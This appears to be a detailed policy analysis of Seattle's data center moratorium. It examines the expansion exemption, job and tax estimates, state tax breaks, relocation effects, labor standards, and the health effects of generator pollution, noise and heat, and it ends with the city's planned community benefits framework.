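The Council explained in the ordinance's findings that it wanted to support the data needs of existing businesses, government, healthcare and education, and to recognize what they had already invested in their facilities. For example, a hospital renting space in a full data center might otherwise have to move its computers elsewhere to add more.

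The total could theoretically be very large. If each of about 30 existing data centers added the maximum:

30 × 20 MVA = 600 MVA

At a power factor of 0.95, that is 570 MW, which is about half of the city's average electricity use and more than one and a half times the 369 MW that prompted the moratorium. The journalist Adam Willems called this a "doomsday scenario", according to Krieg in *Seattle Bans Construction Of New Large Scale Data Centers*. Ben Jones of 350 Seattle told Krieg that the exemption "invalidates a large amount of what this moratorium was meant to accomplish".

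600 MVA is very unlikely for several reasons. First, fewer than 30 sites are probably eligible. The City of Seattle mentioned only "several" smaller data centers, all downtown, in the ordinance's findings, and The Urbanist placed the 30 in the Seattle area, which would include neighboring cities. If the 30 included the 18 data centers in Tukwila's industrial park, only 12 would be in Seattle, and the maximum would fall to 240 MVA.

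The existing sites are also small. Oladimeji puts the capacity of Digital Realty's site in the Westin Building at 13 MW, so a 20 MVA addition would more than double it. In Tukwila, the 17 data centers that report their maximum power average about 5 to 7 MW. A site of that size would need roughly four times its current power to use the full allowance. Many sites, especially those on a few floors of an office tower, would have no room for the extra transformers, generators and cooling equipment.

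Electricity is another obstacle. Any data center asking for 10 MVA or more has to pay City Light's higher charges and wait until the utility has secured the power. City Light could not quickly serve 600 MVA of new load even if every operator were willing to pay.

The critics still have a point about smaller totals, since five expansions of 20 MVA each would add 100 MVA, about as much as the two large projects that escaped the moratorium. The exemption does not reserve the new capacity for hospitals or public agencies, so an operator could rent all of it to an AI company. It also limits each application to 20 MVA but does not clearly prevent a second application. The Council's reason supports allowing some growth, but it does not explain why a 6 MW data center should be able to add 20 MVA. SDCI could propose a better rule, such as capping expansion at a percentage of a site's current capacity,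 with a higher cap for operators that can show a public need.

### Electrical capacity on permit forms

Until this year, the city could not easily tell from its land use permits how much power a data center would need. When Digital Realty filed its plans in May, it was still assessing the project's power needs. The ordinance directed SDCI to change its checklist so that a land use application is incomplete unless it states the project's electrical capacity in MVA.

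The requirement applies to every kind of project, so over time SDCI will be able to compare data centers with the laboratories, apartment towers and factories that might use the same land. SDCI could also notice if several applications came in just under 20 MVA, a likely sign that developers were sizing projects to stay below the threshold.

Existing data centers have to report the new information only if they apply for a land use permit, and an operator that replaces old computers with more powerful ones may not need a permit. To cover those sites, SDCI would have to match its permit records with City Light's service records. The department also needs to tell applicants what to count as capacity, because a developer could otherwise report only the power it expects to use at first, rather than what its equipment could eventually carry.

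## Jobs and the economy: impact estimates

In May 2026, Mayor Wilson called for an economic report estimating how many people data centers would employ and where developers would go if Seattle restricted or banned large ones. The report should also cover how the facilities fit into the city's emergency planning. It has no due date, and web searches in early December 2026 found no published copy.

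Co-location facilities in Seattle process data for 911 call centers and hospitals, so emergency planners need to know which buildings those services depend on, how long the generators can run and whose power City Light should restore first after an earthquake. Storing hospital records nearby shortens the connections that could break, but exposes the records to the same earthquake as the hospital. A careful hospital would therefore keep copies both nearby and far away, which is a reason to keep some data center capacity in the city, though not necessarily a 100 MW center.

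### How a job estimate reaches its total

Economists divide the jobs a data center supports into three groups. Direct jobs are at the data center. Indirect jobs are at its suppliers, such as security firms and equipment repairers. Induced jobs are at the shops, restaurants and clinics where all these workers spend their wages. Analysts can count direct jobs from payrolls, but they usually estimate the rest with an input-output model, which uses records of what each industry buys from the others. They often express the result as a multiplier.

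The choice of multiplier can matter more than anything about the building. Take an invented data center with 50 permanent employees:

| Extra jobs assumed per direct job | Extra jobs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 |
| 4 | 200 | 250 |
| 6 | 300 | 350 |

The last two multipliers are the range that members of a state workgroup saw in 2025, according to the Washington Department of Revenue's *Data Center Workgroup* (2025). In a study for the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, the consulting firm PwC estimated a multiplier near the lower one. It put Washington's 2023 total at 47,960 jobs, of which 8,990 were direct, or 4.3 extra jobs for each direct one. *Seattle data center moratorium*, on the website of the radio station Newstalk 870, then described the industry as "employing over 47,000 people", which is more than five times the direct count.

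These multipliers are statewide, so they can overstate how many jobs a single city gains. Quincy, a farming town in central Washington, has a large cluster of data centers that directly employ about 900 people. Four to six extra jobs for each of those would make a total of 4,500 to 6,300, in a town of about 8,500 including children, so most of the extra jobs must be elsewhere. Seattle would probably keep a larger share because it has more suppliers, but a statewide multiplier doesn't measure that share.

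Input-output models also tend to assume that the workers would otherwise be idle. This is fairly reasonable for construction in Washington. Unions told the workgroup that nearly 10,000 of their members were out of work at the start of 2025. The assumption is weaker for network engineers, whom a new data center might hire away from another Seattle company.

### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

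Most of the work a data center creates comes before it opens. Virginia JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia*, a legislative audit from the state with the most data centers, found that the economic benefits came mainly from construction. Industry representatives told the auditors that a typical 250,000-square-foot center might have about 50 full-time workers. At that ratio, the 58,000-square-foot building planned for 301 Virginia Street would employ about 12 people, and the first version of the First Avenue South plan would employ 53 to 64.

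These estimates are rough, partly because co-location facilities house several employers. The state workgroup described one such facility, Centeris in Puyallup, south of Seattle, which its owner, the Benaroya Company, recently refitted. Electricians and other union tradespeople worked about 396,000 hours over 21 months, equal to 190 people working full time for a year. Centeris has 21 full-time data center employees, who would take nine years to work as many hours.

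But those 21 are only some of the people who work there. Outside vendors use another 50 to 100 workers to maintain the equipment, and each tenant has five to ten employees of its own. An analyst could count 21 permanent jobs or well over 100, depending on whom they include. Seattle's report will be hard to compare with other estimates unless it specifies which groups it counts.

### What happened in counties that got data centers

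Another approach is to compare employment before and after a data center opens. But developers tend to choose counties that are already growing, so some of the later growth would have happened anyway.

Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* (2026) summarizes research by the economists Dany Bahar and Greg Wright, who compared places where a large data center opened with places where a developer announced one and then canceled it. Both kinds of place had attracted a developer, so they should be more alike than two counties picked at random. The data covered about 1,500 facilities and 52 canceled projects.

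Employment in data processing rose 56 percent over the first decade, but from a small base, so the estimated gain in a typical county was roughly 100 to 200 jobs. Wages did not change, and home prices rose 2 to 5 percent. Telecommunications jobs increased in counties with hyperscale centers, which big technology companies run for themselves, but not in those with co-location facilities. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all donate to Brookings, though the results do not particularly favor them.

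These figures replace more favorable ones from a May draft, *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (Bahar and Wright, 2026). Bahar and Wright used about 770 facilities and compared each county with other counties instead of canceled projects. They found that total private employment rose 4 to 5 percent.

Yue and Zeng (2026), in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, also compared counties before and after their first data center, using similar counties without one as the control. Employment rose about 0.9 percent in the first three years and 3.5 percent over the longer term. The gain was 4.1 percent in metropolitan counties and negligible in less populous ones. The researchers attribute this difference to cities already having the contractors, suppliers and skilled workers that a data center needs, which keeps more of the money nearby.

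The 4.1 percent average cannot be applied directly to Seattle. In a county with a million jobs, it would mean 41,000 jobs, more than four times the direct jobs that PwC counted in all of Washington. One data center could not plausibly add that many. The average must reflect smaller metropolitan counties, places that later attracted several data centers, or growth from other causes that the comparison did not fully remove.

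Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, tried a third way to isolate the effect. They identified places where old railroad corridors and easy terrain had made long-distance fiber cheap to lay, then used data center growth outside the United States to predict when those places would get more data centers. Neither factor depends on whether a county's economy was booming. They found lasting gains in employment, and higher wages too, which conflicts with the revised Brookings result. House prices also rose, and electricity prices rose later.

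All three studies found that data centers add some jobs. They are less useful for predicting the effect of another one in Seattle, because the city got its first data center long ago and a new one would occupy land that other employers might want. In addition, the public plan for 301 Virginia is for a co-location facility, the type with the smaller effect on employment in the Brookings research. A reasonable estimate for a large project in the city is a few dozen to 200 permanent jobs, plus a year or two of construction work.

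### Tax revenue in a small town and a big city

Quincy's tax gains are much more impressive than its job count. Grant County's ten largest taxpayers paid $4.2 million in property tax in 2006 and $54.3 million in 2025. Seven of the ten are now data centers, six of them in Quincy. The town has used its larger tax base to fund a new city hall and a wastewater plant, and voters approved a bond for a new high school. The town's property tax rate has fallen from $3.12 to $0.88 per thousand dollars of property value.

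The opinion piece in The Seattle Times uses Quincy as its main example but inflates some numbers. It puts the rise in taxes paid by the top ten at nearly 1,300 percent, following a similar figure in the workgroup's report. The 2025 total was almost 13 times the 2006 total, an increase of about 1,180 percent. The piece also puts the fall in tax rates at some 70 percent over the past decade, but that is the drop since 2006. The drop since 2016 was 55 percent. That rate covers only the city's part of a homeowner's property tax bill.

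Still, Quincy's gain was large. Seattle could not expect a similar gain, because its taxable property is worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The First Avenue South plan, nominally valued at $220 million, would add around a tenth of a percent or less to that total. A data center's computers can be worth several times as much as the building, which would raise the figure, but they lose value quickly.

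### The state's tax exemptions

Washington has two sales tax exemptions for data centers, one for rural areas and one for its three most populous counties: King (which includes Seattle), Pierce and Snohomish. Both cover servers, the equipment that manages their electricity, and the labor to install them. Companies still pay sales tax on the building's shell and cooling system and get no break on property tax. The state sales tax rate alone is 6.5 percent, according to the Washington Office of Financial Management's *Steps toward a fairer tax system*, so the exemption is valuable to a company buying thousands of servers.

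An audit of the urban exemption provides the best local evidence on what the state gets in return. *2026 tax preference review* (Whitaker, van Moorsel and Thomas, 2026) estimated that companies saved $42.4 million between 2023 and 2026. The companies reported adding 53 permanent jobs and supporting nearly 300 temporary construction jobs. That is $800,000 in forgone tax for each permanent job, though the jobs may outlast the exemption and the refitted buildings also paid more property tax. No company used the exemption to build a new data center, and the auditors recommended letting it expire.

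Lawmakers had already cut back both exemptions in March. Senate Bill 6231 ended the break for refurbishing data centers from July 1, and replacement servers no longer qualify in rural or urban counties, according to a bill summary from the Washington House of Representatives (2026). The urban exemption now covers only new construction, which no company had used it for. It expires on June 30, 2028, so a Seattle project that starts in 2027 might still benefit. Governor Ferguson wants to end what remains sooner.

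Public debate about these exemptions involves a confusing range of sums:

| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $584 million | Savings that data centers and their tenants reported statewide, 2012–2023 |
| $118 million | The same, for 2023 alone |
| Almost $200 million | Tax breaks reported for 2025, by the environmental justice group Front and Centered's count |
| $42.4 million | The urban exemption alone, 2023–2026 |
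| $46.4 million | An earlier forecast for the urban exemption in fiscal 2026–27 |
| $63.1 million | Expected revenue from the March bill through June 2027 |
| $143.9 million | Expected revenue from the March bill, July 2027 to June 2029 |
| $25 million a year | Expected revenue from ending the last tax break |

Many of the differences come from the years and exemptions each figure covers. The forecast in Washington JLARC's *2026 tax preference performance reviews* was higher than the auditors' later estimate, which covered a longer period, probably because the forecast overestimated how many companies would use the urban exemption.

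Other gaps are harder to explain. GeekWire (2026) reported a Department of Revenue forecast for the March bill that averages $72 million a year from mid-2027, but Sundberg gave about $50 million a year for the same change. The higher figure might include local sales taxes. Even with the $25 million added, the total is far below the almost $200 million for 2025. The Governor's Office did not answer The Urbanist's question about the difference. Forecasters may have assumed that companies would buy fewer servers in Washington once they had to pay the tax, whereas the 2025 figure reflects purchases already made.

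Whether an exemption is a subsidy depends on the purpose of the sales tax. The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) argues that states normally exempt manufacturers' machinery without demanding jobs in return, and that servers should be treated the same way. Washington does exempt factory machinery, but lawmakers explicitly intended the urban exemption to create or keep jobs, so it is fair to judge it by how many it produced.

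### Where the data centers would go

Before the Council acted, Government Technology reported that Equinix and Prologis still had plans for three data centers that could use 249 MW. The effects of turning them away depend on where they would go instead:

| Destination | Jobs and taxes | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Tukwila | Jobs within commuting distance; local taxes go to Tukwila | City Light still supplies the power |
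| Quincy | Some work for traveling construction crews; local taxes go to Grant County | Another utility supplies it, from the same regional market |
| Central Oregon | The same, but Washington also loses the state taxes | Another utility supplies it, from the same regional market |

It has become harder to build data centers in cities near Seattle. Federal Way passed a one-year moratorium in July, following Burien and other Washington cities (Josie, 2026, *Federal Way passes 1-year moratorium on data centers*).

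Oregon has no sales tax, and companies have used that in negotiations. Before Washington created its first exemption, Yahoo warned lawmakers that it might move its data centers to Oregon if it didn't get a sales tax exemption, according to ProPublica. The March bill strengthens the incentive to leave Washington. A company replacing $100 million of servers there now owes $6.5 million in state sales tax, plus local tax, and will owe a similar amount when it replaces them again in three to five years.

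Researchers disagree about how much taxes affect where data centers are built. According to the workgroup, state audits in Virginia and Georgia concluded that up to 90 percent of the investment would not have happened without tax exemptions. Brookings found that incentives equaled only about 2 percent of construction investment in hyperscale counties, where power, land and fiber mattered more, but 62 percent in co-location counties. Industry members of the workgroup said that without electricity, none of the other factors mattered.

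Seattle City Light already makes large data centers wait until it has secured power for them, so some developers would leave even without a moratorium. The report should compare the effects of a ban with what would happen under that wait, rather than assume that every proposed center would otherwise be built.

Sabey's plans show how easily someone could mistake ordinary business for relocation. Sabey, one of the developers that approached City Light, withdrew a request for 68 MW at its Tukwila campus in the spring, and by July the state was reviewing its expansion in East Wenatchee. But the company withdrew the request before the Council voted, the moratorium would not have covered the Tukwila site, and Sabey already had permission for the East Wenatchee building.

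Utilities' records of requests for power would be better evidence. Analysts could compare requests in Grant County and central Oregon before and after June 2026 with those in similar places farther from Seattle. A developer may ask several utilities about the same project, so analysts would need to match requests by company, which nondisclosure agreements could make difficult. Signed contracts would be stronger evidence than inquiries. For co-location, rents at existing Seattle facilities might be the better indicator, because a shortage of local space would raise them.

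### What supporters and critics expect

The moratorium's opponents argue that Seattle is rejecting infrastructure its economy depends on. The Council partly agreed, writing in the ordinance that the technology sector may need data centers more as AI grows. But a technology company's computers do not have to be in the same city as its offices. Amazon has no data centers in Seattle, according to CoStar's *Amazon's hometown set to become biggest city to ban data center development*, and several Amazon employees testified for the moratorium.

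The Seattle Times piece argues that distance from data centers slows AI tools down and that the city's poorest residents will suffer most. Light travels through fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip to Quincy adds only a few milliseconds, too little for anyone using a classroom tutor to notice. The argument is stronger for co-location customers who need fast links to many networks in one building. The piece also praises data centers for bringing broadband to rural areas, which is if anything a reason to build them outside Seattle.

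Its economic case relies on the earlier Brookings results, including wage gains of 3 to 4 percent that the revised version no longer supports. Brookings did not date the revision, so the new figures may not have been available in August.

Critics say that data centers employ few permanent workers and that their tax breaks are costly, and local evidence mostly supports both claims. Some also blame data centers for jobs lost to AI. Food & Water Watch's *No data centers in Seattle* includes lost jobs in its case for a moratorium, and The Urbanist reported that Councilmember Juarez listed "boom and bust employment" and automation among the concerns her staff had found. AI may well eliminate jobs in Seattle, but a local ban would do little to prevent this because the AI can run in Quincy as easily as in SODO.

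In its May resolution, the labor council MLK Labor asked the city for recommendations on standards for local data centers and, separately, on protecting workers from the effects of AI. Its members have interests on both sides. The council noted that many construction workers are traveling to other states to build data centers.

### Labor standards

The Council did not define the "labor standards and onsite workforce requirements" that the Office of Sustainability and Environment (OSE) must consider for its community benefits framework. The Washington State Labor Council's *Resolution In Support Of High-Road Standards for Data Center Development* (2026) gives some idea of what unions will ask for:

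- project labor agreements, which set pay and working conditions with unions before construction starts
- prevailing wages, meaning the standard local rate for each trade
- investment in registered apprenticeships
- respect for the right to organize, during construction and afterward
- permanent jobs with good pay, benefits and prospects

The apprenticeship demand responds to a shortage of work for apprentices. More than 1,700 of the construction workers out of work in early 2025 were apprentices, who cannot finish their training without working on job sites. Large data centers could provide some of that work, but only during construction or refitting.

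An onsite workforce requirement would affect permanent jobs more directly. If the city demanded 40 workers at a building that needs 12, the operator would have to pay 28 people it didn't need or build elsewhere. Requiring operators to employ maintenance workers directly might do more good, since outside vendors do most of that work at Centeris.

The city may have trouble making all of this mandatory because federal labor law limits its power to require union agreements on private projects. OSE might have to seek them as voluntary commitments, and developers would want something in return. The state labor council suggests expanding construction tax incentives statewide, but the governor is trying to end the last exemption.

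## Health and neighborhoods: pollution studies, testimony and consultation

In the moratorium ordinance, the City of Seattle declared that air pollution, noise and heat from data centers could affect residents' health, but it gave no measurements. The city plans to deal with most of this pollution, noise and heat through the community benefits framework, which is also to include labor standards. The Office of Sustainability and Environment (OSE) has until February 1, 2027 to develop the framework.

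A data center can pollute the air around its building, when it runs its own generators, and around the power plants that supply its electricity, which may be hundreds of miles away. Participants in Seattle's public debate have often conflated the two.

### Exhaust from backup generators

Most data centers keep diesel generators in case the power fails. The generators' exhaust contains nitrogen dioxide and fine particles, which can cause asthma, heart disease and early death. Operators have to test the generators even if the power never fails, often for 10 to 20 hours a year, according to *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a study of data center pollution across the United States. In 2023, generators at Virginia's data centers emitted about 7 percent of what their permits allowed, and some sites in Quincy, in central Washington, have emitted 3 to 12 percent.

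Axios' *New reports raise pollution questions about Virginia data centers* (2026) describes a Washington Post analysis of permits for thousands of generators at Virginia data centers. The analysis found that pollution from the generators could contribute to premature deaths even if they rarely ran. During a long blackout, a data center could reach its yearly emissions limit within a few days.

Diesel exhaust during a five-day blackout could be heavy without violating the federal air quality standard for nitrogen dioxide. Regulators take each day's highest hourly reading and find the 98th percentile of those readings for the year, which in effect ignores the seven worst days. They then average the annual results over three years.

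City Light's rule that new data centers must cut demand when the grid is under strain could also increase generator use, because operators could comply by switching to diesel instead of pausing some computing. Han and colleagues note that federal rules let data centers run backup generators for up to 50 hours a year for this kind of purpose, under certain conditions. City Light's worst shortages would come during winter cold snaps, when still air often traps pollution near the ground. OSE and City Light would need to agree on whether switching to diesel meets the requirement.

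### Noise and heat

Cooling fans run all year, so they may bother neighbors more than generators do. Noise levels in decibels do not add up like ordinary numbers:

total noise (dB) = noise of one machine (dB) + 10 × log₁₀(number of identical machines)

If one fan produces 50 decibels at the property line, 40 fans at the same distance produce about 66. Most people would hear that as roughly three times as loud as one fan. A useful noise limit would therefore apply to the whole site rather than to each machine. It would also be stricter at night.

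Walls can considerably reduce the noise that reaches people outside a data center. Reporters from South Seattle Emerald visited DataBank's data center in Tukwila, where four generators and a pumping station stand in a walled yard. The equipment made conversation difficult inside the yard, but the reporters noticed little noise outside. They visited only once, took no sound measurements, and the site is fairly small. The Seattle Mayor's Office warned in May that data center noise can cause headaches, stress and poor sleep, but it did not say how loud the noise would have to be or how close people would have to live.

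A data center drawing 50 megawatts gives off about as much heat as 33,000 portable space heaters. Air cooling releases this heat into the surrounding air. Cooling towers release much of it by evaporating water, which warms the air less but uses more water. How much a neighborhood would warm depends on the wind, the height of the equipment and the distance to the nearest homes. The city could measure this warming by placing temperature sensors on both sides of an existing data center, and around a new site before and after it opens.

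Nearby buildings can use some of the heat. Councilmember Bob Kettle said one downtown data center heats about half a dozen other buildings. It may be the Westin Building, though GeekWire did not name it. If the heat replaces gas boilers, it also reduces local air pollution. But buildings need little heating in July, so a data center would still release most of its heat outdoors in hot weather, when extra heat is most dangerous.

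### The source of the mayor's figures

In her May 1 statement, Mayor Wilson included two striking figures. She wrote that data center pollution might lead to 600,000 "additional" asthma cases a year nationwide by 2030, along with about 1,300 premature deaths. She credited the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. Brennan and Finn (2025), in *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit*, wrote its guide for opponents of data center expansion, and the mayor's wording also appears on AI Now Institute's *Air Pollution* page. The numbers come from Han and colleagues, whose wording is more careful:

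| | Mayor's Office | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Year | By 2030 | 2028 |
| Asthma | 600,000 additional "asthma cases" | About 600,000 "asthma symptom cases" |
| Deaths | 1,300 | 1,262, with a range of 947 to 1,576 |
| Assumed growth | Not stated | High; with low growth, 705 deaths |

The most important difference is in the asthma wording. A symptom case is a single episode, such as needing an inhaler, so one person can have many in a year. The mayor's version sounds as if 600,000 people would develop asthma. The word "additional" is also ambiguous, because the estimate covers pollution from all data centers, including existing ones. The researchers estimated that data center pollution caused 433 deaths in 2023.

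The later date probably comes from an earlier version of the paper. Musto's *Air pollution caused by AI tech could lead to 1,300 U.S. deaths* reported the deaths as an annual figure by 2030, and Tech Policy Press' *Data center boom risks health of already vulnerable communities* used the same year for the asthma figure. Center for Health Journalism's *The AI data center boom will harm the health of communities* wrongly attributes all 1,300 deaths to asthma; the researchers estimated deaths linked to fine particles in general.

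The estimates come from a chain of calculations, not from counting patients:

1. Han and colleagues estimated how much electricity data centers use in each of 14 grid regions, and what share of the region's total that is.
2. They attributed the same share of the region's power plant pollution to data centers.
3. They added pollution from backup generators, assuming that these emit 10 percent of what their permits allow. They based the rate on Virginia and applied it to other states.
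4. They entered the emissions into COBRA, a screening model from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which estimates how pollution spreads and how much it changes the air in each county.
5. COBRA converted those changes into deaths and illnesses, using results from earlier health studies.

For deaths, the last step uses this relationship:

deaths avoided = usual deaths × (1 − e^(−β × reduction in fine particles))

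Here β (beta) measures how strongly fine particles affect the death rate. The researchers used a low value of 0.00639 and a high value of 0.01133, with particles measured in micrograms per cubic meter. In a place with 10,000 deaths a year, cutting fine particles by 0.1 micrograms per cubic meter would prevent about 6 deaths at the low value and 11 at the high one. Nobody could detect such a small change in a city's death records, so researchers have to rely on models.

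The method is reasonable for a national estimate, but some of the inputs are old. COBRA's pollution forecasts for 2028 reflect regulations as of May 2018. The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, found no public analysis of how 30 recent federal actions would change the estimates.

### What a national projection shows about Seattle

Most of the deaths in the projection come from power plants, not from generators at data centers:

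| Estimated US deaths | Backup generators | Power plants |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 32 | 401 |
| 2028, low growth | 54 | 650 |
| 2028, high growth | 97 | 1,165 |

*Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (Borenstein and McDermott, 2026) reported that Harvard researchers examined 403 of the country's largest data centers and found that more than half of the centers' electricity came from fossil fuels. By contrast, Seattle City Light gets about 77 percent of its power from dams, which don't emit the pollutants that come from burning fossil fuels.

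Han and colleagues wrote that nobody should use their results to support or oppose a specific project. A rough calculation illustrates the problem with doing so. If the five projects that developers discussed with City Light ran at their full 369 MW all year, they would use about 3.2 terawatt-hours of electricity. At the national rate for 2028, pollution from that electricity use would cause about seven deaths a year across the country. Backup generators alone would cause about one death every two years. The generator estimate is also unreliable for Seattle, because generators in a dense city expose more people than the same generators near farmland.

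However, leaving out power plants altogether could understate the projects' pollution. The output of City Light's dams is already fully committed, so a new data center would need additional power. If that power came from wind farms, it would add almost no air pollution. In a dry winter, though, City Light might buy some of it on the wholesale market, where gas plants supply part of the electricity, and people living near those plants would breathe the pollution. State law requires utilities to reach 100 percent renewable or non-emitting electricity by 2045, which would eventually reduce this risk.

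Location also matters greatly in other estimates. Next 10's *California data center emissions tripled from 2019 to 2023* puts the health costs of that state's data centers at up to $266 million a year by 2028. That is just over 1 percent of the high-growth national estimate of $20.9 billion, although California has more than a tenth of the US population.

Seattle could get a much better estimate for a specific project by using the number and type of generators, how long they run, the height of their exhaust stacks, and the number of people living downwind. There is a precedent in the state, as the Washington Department of Ecology published a health impact assessment for Sabey's expansion in East Wenatchee.

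### Pollution measured near a data center

Direct measurements of pollution from data centers are rare. The best recent example is from Southaven, Mississippi, where a fleet of gas turbines powers Colossus 2, an AI data center. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of nitrogen dioxide there from two satellites.

Researchers compared the air within 5 kilometers of the turbines with the air in similar areas 10 to 20 kilometers away, then checked how the difference had changed since 2024 and 2025. From April to July 2026, the extra nitrogen dioxide near the turbines rose by about half of the area's earlier average. No other location among the 656 they examined had such an unusual increase. The increase grew as the company added turbines, and the pollution followed the wind. Two nearby power plants emitted too little to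 explain the increase.

About 116,000 people live in the most affected area. Roughly three-quarters of them are Black, and two-thirds live across the state line in Tennessee. The nearest official nitrogen dioxide monitor that had recently been active was 25 kilometers away. The researchers estimated that the turbines cause about four premature deaths a year. That estimate comes from a model, unlike the increase in nitrogen dioxide.

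Southaven is a poor comparison for a data center that gets its power from City Light. Southaven's turbines ran as the main power supply and had a capacity of about 1,500 MW by May, while backup generators run for a few hours a year. Satellites would probably miss most generator tests.

The case does reveal a possible gap in Seattle's plans. Under the work plan, OSE will consider limiting fossil fuels for backup generation, but the plan does not mention turbines that run all day. A rule that covered only backup equipment could leave out the most polluting option. Some developers install their own turbines because connecting to the grid takes years, and City Light now makes large data centers wait until it has secured power for them. Mississippi regulators treated the Southaven turbines as temporary, which exempted them from the limits in a power plant permit. Nearly all the estimated deaths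 came from units without selective catalytic reduction, a system that removes most nitrogen oxides from exhaust.

Conley (2026), in *Data center pollution linked to hundreds of premature deaths per year*, reported on another recent study. The study's total of hundreds of deaths a year is similar in scale to the 433 that Han and colleagues estimated for 2023. Its lead author stressed that the effects on air quality spread "across a large region".

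### Concerns in South Seattle and Tukwila

The projects still under consideration in late May were in SoDo and Tukwila. Residents of South Seattle already live with more pollution than those in richer parts of the city and have higher rates of childhood asthma, according to the South Seattle Emerald's *What AI Data Centers Could Mean for South Seattle Communities*. The article's author disclosed volunteering on the board of 350 Seattle, which campaigned for the moratorium. A City Light spokesperson told the newspaper that developers, not the utility, had chosen the locations.

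Existing illness changes how much harm new pollution does. In the formula above, the number of deaths depends on how many people in the area would die anyway, and asthma models often work similarly. The same exhaust could therefore trigger more attacks in a neighborhood where more children have asthma, a difference that a citywide average would hide.

The environmental justice group Front and Centered studied 81 data centers across Washington. Inside Climate News' *More Than Half of Washington State’s Data Centers* reported that over half were in the census tracts with the highest proportions of people of color. Nearly half were in tracts that scored 7 or higher on the state's 10-point map of environmental health risks. The map ranks tracts into ten equal groups, so about 40 percent of all tracts score 7 or higher, which makes the second result weaker than it sounds. The study showed where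 data centers are but not how much pollution they add, and industrial zoning could explain part of the pattern.

The study is still relevant to zoning because, if SDCI directs data centers to industrial land, they may end up near people who already breathe the dirtiest air. Tukwila's data centers are clustered near a residential neighborhood. Residents there could tell the city whether they hear fans at night or smell diesel when operators test their generators, and investigators could compare these accounts with the generator logs.

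Outside counts of Seattle's data centers, like the city's own, are inconsistent. KIRO 7's *Seattle City Council holds public hearing on future of AI data centers* (2026) cites an online map showing 59 in Seattle. South Seattle Emerald, using a website called Data Center Map, counted at least a dozen, mainly downtown. The larger number may include the suburbs. Health officials could not use either count to determine how many generators there are.

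### Emails and hearings

Opposition grew quickly after the public learned of the five projects. By April 20, people had sent the Council more than 37,000 letters in about 30 hours, according to KIRO 7's *Pushback swiftly grows against data center proposal in Seattle* (2026). Twenty-six environmental, labor and public health groups followed on May 19, urging the Council to act quickly. Food & Water Watch's *25+ Groups Call on City Council To Pass Data Center Moratorium* (2026) lists the Seattle Education Association and the hospitality union Unite Here Local 8 among the signers.

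Councilmembers had received more than 98,000 emails by June 9, probably from fewer people than that. The Guardian's *Seattle, home to Amazon and Microsoft, poised to pass moratorium* reported that Councilmember Eddie Lin's office alone had received more than 10,000 from local residents. If each message went to all nine councilmembers, about 11,000 messages would account for the total. Even 11,000 would be a very large response to a local zoning bill.

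Nobody spoke in favor of data centers at the June 9 meeting, and many speakers wanted a permanent ban. Members of Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, who do not speak for most Amazon workers, asked for renewable energy requirements and labor protections. They criticized an industry that their own employer helps lead.

The Council held its legally required hearing on the moratorium on July 15. KIRO 7 reported that nearly every speaker wanted to keep the restrictions. One argued that data centers should pay for new renewable power or face a ban. Another feared that new data centers would expose people in South Seattle and Tukwila to "heat islands" and more pollution. The hearing began at 9:30 on a Wednesday morning, a difficult time for many people with jobs to attend.

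Testimony is good evidence of what worries people and how strongly they feel. It can also reveal problems that officials have missed, such as noise at a particular address. But speakers choose to attend, so the share of them who oppose data centers is weak evidence of the share of residents who do. Emails, however many, cannot establish how much pollution a generator would add. The Council could reasonably use the hearings to decide what to study, then rely on measurements to judge the size of the harm.

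The nearest substitute for a Seattle poll is DHM Research's *Opinions on AI, Data Centers, and Energy in Washington State*, which surveyed residents statewide in late 2025, before the dispute began. It found that 55 percent supported developing data centers in Washington, while 46 percent favored and 43 percent opposed one in their own area. Residents of King County, which includes Seattle, were among the most supportive in the state, but about six in ten of them thought data centers should pay more for electricity than other customers do.

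Opinion may have shifted since then, and the county includes many suburbs. The pollsters also described data centers as essential for online services before asking about them, and mentioned high electricity use but not noise, water or pollution. In its national poll in March, Gallup asked specifically about AI data centers and found that seven in ten Americans opposed them in their communities. A new survey of randomly chosen Seattle residents could show how widely they share the views expressed at the hearings.

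### What OSE's framework is to cover

OSE's team is to consult the Puget Sound Clean Air Agency, unions, companies, tribes, advocates and neighborhood groups. The air agency has relevant expertise, but the list does not include the county health department, which would know more about asthma rates in particular neighborhoods.

The City of Seattle asked the team to consider general pollution standards, monitoring, maximum noise levels and limits on fossil fuels for backup power.

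The AI Now Institute recommends that cities ban diesel generators. If a city allows them, the group wants operators to install pollution controls and notify neighbors before each test. A ban would be difficult for a data center that supports hospitals or 911 calls, since batteries might not last through a long outage after an earthquake. Requiring cleaner generators is more practical. Han and colleagues note that generators meeting the federal Tier 4 standard emit less than the Tier 2 models common in Northern Virginia, but cost more and are more complicated to run.

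AI Now also recommends continuous air monitoring at the edge of each site. In SoDo, monitors would mostly detect pollution from trucks and other traffic, because the generators would be off more than 99 percent of the time. Logs of generator hours and fuel use would be cheaper and more informative in a normal year. Monitors would be more useful during a long blackout, or at a site that generated its own power.

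Some of the contributions OSE is to consider would directly offset a data center's effects. Trees can cool a street, and a district energy system can use waste heat. Money for affordable housing, daycare or transportation, or for reusing empty commercial space and polluted land, would benefit the city but would not reduce fan noise for neighbors.

### Voluntary commitments and permit conditions

The Council left it to OSE to sort the measures into voluntary commitments and, where the law allows, permit requirements. The city can enforce a permit requirement against every developer whose project meets the rule's criteria, whereas a voluntary commitment binds only developers who agree to it, usually through a contract.

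US constitutional law limits what a city can demand in return for a permit. The demand has to relate to the harm a project would cause and be roughly proportional to it. Based on that principle, the likely division is:

| Measure | Likely form |
|---|---|
| Noise limits and sound barriers | Permit condition |
| Cleaner generators and limits on testing hours | Permit condition, coordinated with the air agency |
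| Public reporting of energy and water use | Permit condition or utility agreement |
| Connection to district energy | Either, depending on the site |
| Money for housing or daycare | Mostly voluntary |

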